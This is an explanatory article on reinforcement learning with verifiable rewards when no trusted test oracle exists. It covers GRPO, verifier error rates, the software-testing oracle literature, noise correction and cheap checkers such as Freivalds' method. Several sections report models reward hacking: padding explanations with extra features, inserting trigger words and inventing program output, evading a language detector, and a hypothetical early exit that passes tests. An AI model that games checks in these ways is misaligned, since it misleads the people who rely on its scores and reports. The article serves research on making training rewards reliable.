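# Training with Automatic Rewards When No Trusted Answer Exists

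## What a test oracle is and which tasks lack one

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, each complete output is a *rollout*, and the procedure that computes the reward is the *verifier*, whether or not it is reliable.

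Automatic scoring usually relies on something people already trust, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or an established set of tests for a program. Many tasks have neither. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem and have worked on it since the late 1970s. People who train language models have adopted several of their methods, which still have the same weaknesses.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published family of models. Before then, developers usually trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed checking function and keeps the rest of the set-up. In *Tulu 3*, a verifiably correct output received 10 points and any other output received none. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with *DeepSeek-R1*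 (2025). Its researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed *reward hacking* in large training runs, where the policy raised its reward without doing the intended task any better. With rule-based checks alone, their first model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam.

### The training loop

One step of RLVR, in DeepSeek's version, goes like this:

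1. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for the same task. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so every step yielded 512 of them.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, normally 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For mathematics it extracts the final answer from an agreed place in the text and compares it with the known one. For code it compiles the program and runs it on predefined tests.
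3. The training algorithm turns the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how each rollout did relative to the rest of its group.
4. The optimizer raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. A cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, keep the steps small.

The algorithm in the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a rollout with reward $r_i$ the advantage is

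$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a task. GRPO takes the group mean as that estimate and saves the network.

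Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the formula implies for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G rollouts pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and the update equals this standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the passing and failing rollouts. The contrast therefore gets the most weight when the group splits evenly, and a unanimous group, which has no contrast, produces no update. Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a task one time in twenty, all the rollouts in a group of eight fail about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

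The formula uses only the rollouts' scores, not whether the rollouts are correct. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier passes one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, much more than each correct rollout got in the group above, which had two. So the source of the scores matters a great deal on hard tasks, where correct rollouts are rare.

### From non-testable programs to the oracle problem

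In software testing, an *oracle* is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field, published in 2015 by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. Testing a program requires an input and a way to tell whether the resulting output is correct. By 2015, researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of inputs but had given much less attention to checking outputs, which Barr and colleagues saw as the bottleneck. In much of industry, a person still judged whether the output was correct.

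For some programs, even a person can't tell whether the output is correct. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Examples include simulations of physical processes and learning algorithms meant to find patterns that no one has found yet. Davis and Weyuker had already proposed a workaround called a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program that someone else writes independently for the same task so that the two outputs can be compared. It is only a pseudo-oracle because the two programs can share a fault and produce the same wrong output, which the comparison would not detect.

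Patel and Hierons point out in *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems* that researchers use "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably for any situation in which applying an oracle is infeasible, and that people regularly test such systems despite the name. The 137 papers in their synthesis, all from before mid-2014, fall into five families of technique: running several versions of a program, checking known relations between its outputs on related inputs (metamorphic testing), writing assertions into the code, training a machine-learning model to act as the oracle, and testing outputs statistically.

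Barr and colleagues sorted a larger set of 694 publications by where the oracle's information comes from. The largest group, 317, dealt with oracles based on a formal statement of what the program should do. Another 245 derived an oracle from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. Only 76 relied on behavior that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash, and 56 dealt with how to manage when no automatic oracle exists.

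They formally define an oracle as a *partial* function that maps a record of inputs and observed responses to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may have no verdict in some cases, which matters for training because a reward function has to return a number every time. They also define an imaginary oracle, the *ground truth*, which is always right and which nobody has except in trivial cases. In RLVR, an oracle counts as *trusted* if trainers can rely on its verdicts. This is a weaker requirement than ground truth, and an answer key or a careful test suite often meets it.

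### Three things a task may lack

To say that a task "has no oracle" runs together three separate lacks.

The task may lack **expected outputs**, a list of inputs with the right result for each. Test suites usually take this form, and such a list can only check results for the inputs on it.

A task may lack a **reference program**, a correct program that already does the job. Anyone who has one can easily produce expected outputs for as many inputs as they like, but a hundred correct input-output pairs do not provide a reference program.

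A task may also lack a **complete specification**, a set of conditions that all correct outputs meet and no incorrect output does. If a machine can evaluate the specification, it can check a result without knowing the answer beforehand. For example, it can check a factorization by multiplying the factors together. Formal specifications are scarce. Barr and colleagues say that they go out of date quickly, and that the prose documents people write instead tend to be partial and ambiguous.

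In practice, a task may have one of these without the others. An old billing system that a company wants to rewrite in a new language provides a reference program, though perhaps nobody could write down its specification. A programming puzzle that a language model has just invented comes with only a prose description. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a method for building test suites for competitive programming, includes a procedure for the second case. It prompts a language model for a brute-force solution, which is slow but should be correct because it is simple. It runs that solution on valid inputs to get ten input-output pairs, and adds an input of maximum length to catch programs that are correct but too slow. The brute-force solution serves as the missing reference program, so any errors in it carry over to the expected outputs.

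The most extreme case is test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps training on the unlabelled tasks it encounters in use. No trusted verifier is available there. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) explains that the method therefore has to construct a surrogate reward from whatever it has.

How common are these lacks? Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than fifty papers that train models on software work by reinforcement learning, and classified the tasks partly by what sort of oracle they offer. A selection:

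| Task | What a checker has to work with | Usual main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | Tests that are cheap to run | Passing the tests |
| Fixing a reported issue in a large codebase | Tests that are expensive to run | Passing the tests, with cheaper signals in support |
| Completing a fragment of code | A fragment that often will not run | Resemblance to the original code |
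| Describing code in words | A reference description | Overlap with the reference text |
| Finding or repairing security flaws | Weak or missing signals from running the code | Agreement with human labels or a known repair |

The tasks in the lower rows of the table have some kind of reference but no real oracle. A description of a program can share most of its words with the reference and still be wrong about what the program does, and Masud and colleagues make the same point about rewards for textual overlap. A task can also fall into these rows because running its tests takes too many resources. They describe one system for fixing issues, SWE-RL, that replaced running the tests with a rule-based reward for similarity.

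The top row is less safe than it looks. Its oracle is easy to obtain because the benchmarks in that row come with tests. A newly written description has no tests, and running a program is not enough to tell whether its output is right.

### An example: merging intervals

A small programming task shows the differences. The input is a list of closed intervals, which include both endpoints. The program must return the sorted list of disjoint intervals that covers exactly the same points. Given [1,3] and [2,5], it should return [1,5]. Given [1,3] and [3,5], it should also return [1,5], because the two intervals share the point 3. Given [1,3] and [4,5], it should return both unchanged, because neither covers the points between 3 and 4.

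The standard solution sorts the intervals by starting point and goes through them in order, keeping track of a current interval. If the next interval starts at or before the end of the current one, the program extends the current one as needed to cover both. If it starts later, the program outputs the current interval and makes the next one current. A common bug is to type < instead of ≤ when comparing the next interval's start with the current one's end. The buggy program handles overlapping and separate intervals correctly, and fails only to merge intervals that touch, such as [1,3] and [3,5].

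The single sentence that states this task specifies it completely, leaving exactly one correct output for each input. This makes the task a convenient example, because one can withhold the expected outputs, the reference program, or part of the specification, see how a given reward scores the buggy program, and still know which outputs are correct.

### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier rewards. If no test contains touching intervals, the buggy merging program passes every test and receives the full reward. A *false negative* is a correct output that the verifier rejects. If the checker compares the output with the text "[1,5]", a program that prints "[1.0, 5.0]" fails even though its answer is right.

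Testers have long known both kinds of error. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them the miss and the false alarm, and he therefore defines an oracle only as a tool that *helps* one decide whether a program passed. Testers often use "positive" for a bug report, while in RLVR the positive event is the reward, so "false positive" and "false negative" can have opposite meanings in the two fields.

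The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rewards, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, a measure of how much signal the verifier carries. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong, which can be far higher. Suppose the policy gets 10 of 100 rollouts right, and the verifier passes all 10 along with 9 of the 90 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 10%, but 9 of the 19 rewarded rollouts are wrong.

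These errors can occur even when the answer is known. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that "a verifier is not an oracle" in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Their simplest example is that a string comparison may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, although the two are equal. In an audit they cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. Test suites tend to accept wrong solutions instead. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

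Whether a verifier accepts wrong outputs or rejects correct ones depends largely on the logic of its check. A condition is *necessary* for correctness if every correct output meets it, and *sufficient* if every output that meets it is correct. In the interval task, "the output is sorted" is necessary. A verifier that checks only this will never reject a correct answer, but it will reward the empty list, which is both sorted and disjoint. "The output covers the same points as the input" is also necessary, but a program that returns its input unchanged always satisfies it. An exact textual match with a known correct answer is sufficient but not necessary, so it accepts only correct outputs but rejects the correct output with "1.0" in it. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour and *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour, and concede that in general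 no oracle is both.

From the start, RLVR has relied on checks for conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a good reply. Of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3*, half were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with an explicit constraint, such as a length limit, and the verifier checked only the constraint. A reply can meet the constraint and still be useless, and *Tulu 3* describes cases in which training on these prompts over-optimized the constraint.

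### What can stand in for the oracle

The substitutes differ in how much the task must supply. If the task supplies properties that every correct output must have, the verifier can check those, as with sortedness and coverage in the interval task. If it supplies an existing program for the same job, the verifier can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and look for differing outputs, which is called *differential testing*. If it supplies only a description, a language model can write tests from the description before or during training. If it supplies only the question, the verifier can compare the policy's own samples and reward a rollout for agreeing with the others, in its final answer or in how its program behaves.

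Judges and rubrics are another option besides these four. A judge is a language model that evaluates an output, and a rubric is a list of criteria for the judge to apply. Trainers use them in medicine, science and open-ended writing, where there may be nothing to run and no single answer to compare against. The evaluation then depends on another model's reading of the text, which can be badly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

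## How errors in a reward affect training

A verifier that errs at random still carries some signal, and a short calculation shows how much. Let $a$ be the share of rollouts that are correct, and write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. The verifier rewards a correct rollout with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so the expected reward is

$$E[r] = a\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + J a$$

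where J is one minus the two rates. Suppose that 25% of rollouts are correct, the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate 20%. Then J is 0.7 and the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the verifier rewards 200 of the 250 correct ones and 75 of the 750 wrong ones, so about 73% of the rewarded rollouts are correct.

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so the constant FPR term in the formula cancels on average. This leaves J, the difference in expected reward between a correct rollout and a wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ of the noisy rewards, so in a large group a correct rollout's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ on average. In the example, σ is about 0.45 and this gap is about 1.57. A perfect verifier scoring the same rollouts would give a gap of 2.31, so the errors shrink the gap by about a third.

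### Slower learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when GRPO repeats this update many times. In the simplest version of their model, accuracy on a task changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[a(1-a)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%, however small J is. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts. If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Noise with a positive J therefore changes the rate of learning and leaves its "fate" alone. The prediction assumes that the error rates stay fixed, that the policy sometimes gets the task right, and that training can go on indefinitely with no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

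They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test suite's verdicts as correct, then flipped them at chosen rates to introduce errors. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with groups of eight rollouts, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
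|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the endpoint is harder to check because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and either a delay or a permanent loss could explain that.

In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to how fast their model converges late in training, but those late rates favor the run with false positives, so they can't explain the difference. A better explanation is σ. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives rewards about 4% of rollouts, so σ is 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.56. The verifier with only false positives rewards 74% of rollouts, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is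 0.68. In groups of eight, the gap is still larger with only false negatives, but the difference shrinks to 0.75 against 0.60 because nearly three-quarters of that verifier's groups contain no reward and so provide no training signal. By the same formula, the order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time, so the finding that false positives do more harm holds for hard tasks but may not hold for easy ones.

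### Errors that are not random

The discussion so far assumes that errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the task or other features of the output. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

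Some systematic reward errors match mistakes the model already makes. Suppose the expected outputs for the interval-merging task came from a program with the common < bug. The tests then require [1,3] and [3,5] to stay separate, so they reject every correct program and accept every program with that bug. The false-negative rate on this task is 100%, so J is minus the false-positive rate, which makes it negative as soon as any rollout contains the bug. The policy doesn't have to discover the bug because it already writes it some of the time. A reward for agreeing with the majority answer errs in the same way whenever the majority is wrong.

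An *exploitable* error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Suppose the test runner counts a program as passing if it exits before the tests start. Few rollouts exit early at first, so the measured false-positive rate is close to zero and J is high. But early exit earns a reward on every task, whereas the < bug earns a reward only on tasks whose expected outputs reflect the same bug. Training therefore makes early exit more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

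### Injected triggers

Egashira and colleagues built these errors into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the true answer is always known. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps of 64 questions with four rollouts each, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO. They then tested the models on 500 new questions. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct.

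| Error built into the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula delimiter | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
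| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did limited damage even at a rate of 50%. False positives hurt Qwen more and false negatives hurt OLMo more, although J is 0.5 in both random rows. This mixed result is not very surprising, because both models spent much of training above 50% accuracy.

Systematic false negatives were mostly harmless because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then learned arithmetic, but with a delay.

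Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so rollouts in the same group all received the same reward and learning stalled. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then work through the sum, mostly correctly, so accuracy stalled at a respectable level. When the verifier rewarded "python", the policy went beyond inserting the word and wrote something resembling a Python program, then made up the number that the program would have printed.

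To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{*}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. About 60 further trainings each used a different three-word phrase as the trigger. With "To the result", which appeared in 12.1% of initial outputs and had a conditional advantage of 0.27, accuracy plateaued at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common (12.8%) but had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt, with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. Training eliminated it before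 it became common, and accuracy reached 89%.

An exploitable error does the most damage when its trigger is already common and tends to appear in bad work. The trigger "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word during training. Neither J nor the initial error rate captures this. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value gave worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though its initial false-positive rate was lower. This was probably because the one-sided reward pushed the policy consistently too high or too low.

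The overall pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the experiments used only one arithmetic task, with triggers the researchers chose, and a natural verifier may have several flaws that interact.

### Degrading an exact verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses flaws closer to those of real verifiers. Its tasks come from access-control policies, which allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The model must explain a decision by citing features. The explanation's true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of features cited from a set that is enough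 to settle the decision.

They then degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each degraded version, recording the true score separately with the exact verifier. Before training, they measured each version's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. For right-or-wrong rewards, selection error equals (1 − J)/2, so 0.5 corresponds to J = 0. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two seeds.

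| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
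| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090, measured on training tasks | 0.865 |

The check for sufficiency is flawed because citing extra features never makes an explanation insufficient, and the policy learned to exploit this. In one run, the number of features it cited rose from about five to between eight and nine, and a typical late explanation cited eight when only three determined the decision. At the end of the other run, the flawed verifier gave the policy a score of 0.940, but its true score was 0.667. The recall check has the same flaw and led to the same padding. Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every rollout already had the decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps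 produced no update.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. They estimate that the damage is proportional to selection error times the share of steps that produce an update, and that the slope is 2.3 times steeper for optimistic verifiers. Pessimistic noise can still do serious damage. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time hurt about as much as the sufficiency check, because it corrupts about 80% of rollouts. In an earlier version of the training code that didn't cap the size of updates, the same noise drove the true score down to 0.083.

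The experiments were repeated with a second implementation and a second family of models. The sufficiency check reduced the true score in all ten runs, seven of them by more than two standard errors. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The slope ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the effect seems reliable for small models, but its size is unknown.

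### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up in their main experiment, they inverted every test result for its whole group of rollouts with probability p. Up to p = 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached without inverted results. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% the drop was substantial.

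Flipping all the rewards in a group together, with probability $p$, is a mild form of noise. A flip turns each advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so the expected advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$, which has the right sign as long as $p$ is below one half. A unanimous group also stays unanimous. Noise applied to rollouts separately can create differences within a unanimous group and change the order within other groups. At a rate of 10%, noise on individual rollouts or individual tests reduced Qwen's best score from 90.0 to between 85 and 87, though with only two runs per setting.

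Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers taken from the model's own failed attempts. Earlier researchers had used the same data and reported that training on entirely wrong answers did surprisingly little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those, which left 12,769 problems. After training on these, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a standard test set, than it did after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

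Gupta and Joshi attribute the contradiction to the kind of error each paper studied: one used random flips, and the other used wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes. The mechanism supports this explanation, because random flips drawn afresh each time partly cancel over training, while a wrong reference answer pushes the policy in the same direction every time the problem comes up. The policy was also already inclined to give those wrong answers, since its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones.

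The evidence that wrong reference answers harm training more than random flips of test results is weaker than one might expect. With 10% of reference answers wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points. That is well within the 95% interval that Plesner and colleagues report for 5% noise, which runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as a small loss. At a 50% error rate, random flips do more harm. They make correct and incorrect answers equally likely to pass (J = 0), which leaves nothing to learn from the tests. When half the reference answers are wrong, a model can still learn from the other half, and the algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried finished 3 to 7 points below clean training. Neither paper tested both kinds of error on the same task.

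Other results in the two papers are stronger evidence that the kind of error matters. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. There was only one run per judge, and the smaller judge also made more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled noise doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

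Zhu and Kang studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They found faulty reference queries in 372 of the 600 examples they examined. Five models trained on the original examples scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected versions.

Neither account explains why the model ended up well below its starting point when they used random integers as reference answers. J can't explain the drop because, if no rollout gives the reference answer, every rollout in a group should get the same reward, producing no update. Perhaps rare accidental matches caused the drop, since a single rewarded rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

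### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo their effect on the average reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With the rates from the opening example, a reward of 1 becomes 1.286 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.143. A correct rollout then gets 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0, as with a perfect verifier.

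This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the division step. One version divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. The other builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, and multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

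Multiplying by a constant can still help when training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training then settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise weakens the push and so lowers the accuracy at which training settles, no matter how long training runs. Rad and colleagues also find an equilibrium that depends on J when they add the penalty to their model. Multiplying by the constant restores the balance, and weakening the penalty would have much the same effect.

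To estimate the rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, turned half of the correct answers into wrong ones by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the verifier's mistakes. For AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, they found 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives. When they used it to train Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 52.5% without the correction and 59.2% with it, their largest gain with a real reward model. The correction added between 2.3 and 4.5 points for three other pairings of model and reward model on the same data. On code, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

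Gains of two or three points may be due to chance, because a change that should have had no effect moved one result by almost four points. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the correction in ordinary GRPO without changing the divisor, which by their own algebra should train exactly like no correction. With one reward model, it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% without the correction. The correction also recovers only part of a very weak signal. With simulated error rates of 40% and 50%, so that J was 0.1, it raised one model's score from 48.4% to 56.3%, while clean rewards gave 74.3%.

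A larger problem is that the experiments use one pair of error rates for all questions. Suppose half the questions have correct reference answers, with J = 1, and the other half have wrong ones that the model tends to give, with J = −0.4. The average J is 0.3, so the correction multiplies every update by about 3.3, including the updates on the second half, which move the policy in the wrong direction.

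Zhu and Kang tested a related method, forward correction, under these conditions. Even with the true noise rates, which nobody would have in practice, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than with clean training. One could in principle estimate J separately for each question, but that would require trusted verdicts for each one, and anyone who had those could correct the reference answer instead.

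### Consulting a trusted oracle now and then

If a trusted oracle exists but is impractical to use at every step, training can alternate between it and a flawed verifier, as Egashira and colleagues did. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed on that schedule, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse took the exact verifier every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, using the exact verifier every 10 steps requires 12,800 trusted verdicts, while using it every second step requires 64,000.

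In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger even when training succeeded. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The flawed verifier then rewarded every rollout, so rewards did not differ within a group and the steps that used this verifier had almost no effect. Nearly all the learning came from the steps that used the exact verifier.

They also made the triggers unreliable. When "python" earned its false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all, and training was close to normal. A likely reason is that a policy that gets most sums right earns more by solving them than by using a trick that works half the time. Another way to use a limited number of trusted verdicts may therefore be to check randomly chosen rollouts within every step, so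 that no trigger is rewarded reliably. But on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed, a trick that works half the time would still earn more.

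## Checking properties of the answer

For some tasks, nobody knows the answer in advance, but a proposed answer can be checked almost exactly, with little enough computation to do so at every training step. In all of these tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one.

### Properties that settle correctness

Suppose a rollout claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The obvious check is to multiply A by B again, which takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper one:

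1. Draw a random vector r whose entries are all 0 or 1.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. Accept C if A(Br) equals Cr, and reject it otherwise.

The procedure only multiplies matrices by vectors, and each product takes about n² multiplications. It always accepts a correct product, and it accepts a wrong one with probability at most one half. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry i of Dr is $d_{ij} r_j$ plus terms that don't depend on $r_j$, so at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ makes it zero.

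For example, take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the rollout gives 51 as the last entry. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the check rejects the answer. Two of the four possible vectors expose this error.

Repeating the check with k independent vectors lowers the false-positive rate, the chance of accepting a wrong product, to at most $2^{-k}$. Because the verifier also has no false negatives, J is almost 1. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 vectors take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes less than one time in a million.

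The bound holds for each wrong answer separately, so no particular kind of mistake passes reliably and the policy has nothing to exploit. But this only works if the verifier draws its vectors after the policy has answered. If it used r = (1, 0) every time, the policy could put anything in the second column of C without affecting the check.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended the idea to programs in the late 1980s. Their *program checker* judges a program's output on one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on all inputs and reject if the output on the given input is wrong. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than solving the problem, so that it can't just compute the answer again.

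Their best-known example is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether relabeling the nodes of one graph can turn it into another. If the program answers yes, the checker uses further calls to the program to work out the relabeling, then tests it directly. If the program answers no, the checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, scrambles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first graph. When the graphs really are different, a correct program can always tell which one was picked. But if they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so a program that wrongly answered no has a one-half chance of being caught in each round.

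Researchers have trained models on one task of this kind, integration. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write easier variants of hard integrals, then easier variants of those, and trained it on them by reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on undergraduate-level problems rose from 1% to 82%. The easier variants probably matter a great deal with GRPO-style training, because at a solve rate of 1%, about 92% of eight-rollout groups contain no success and so provide no signal.

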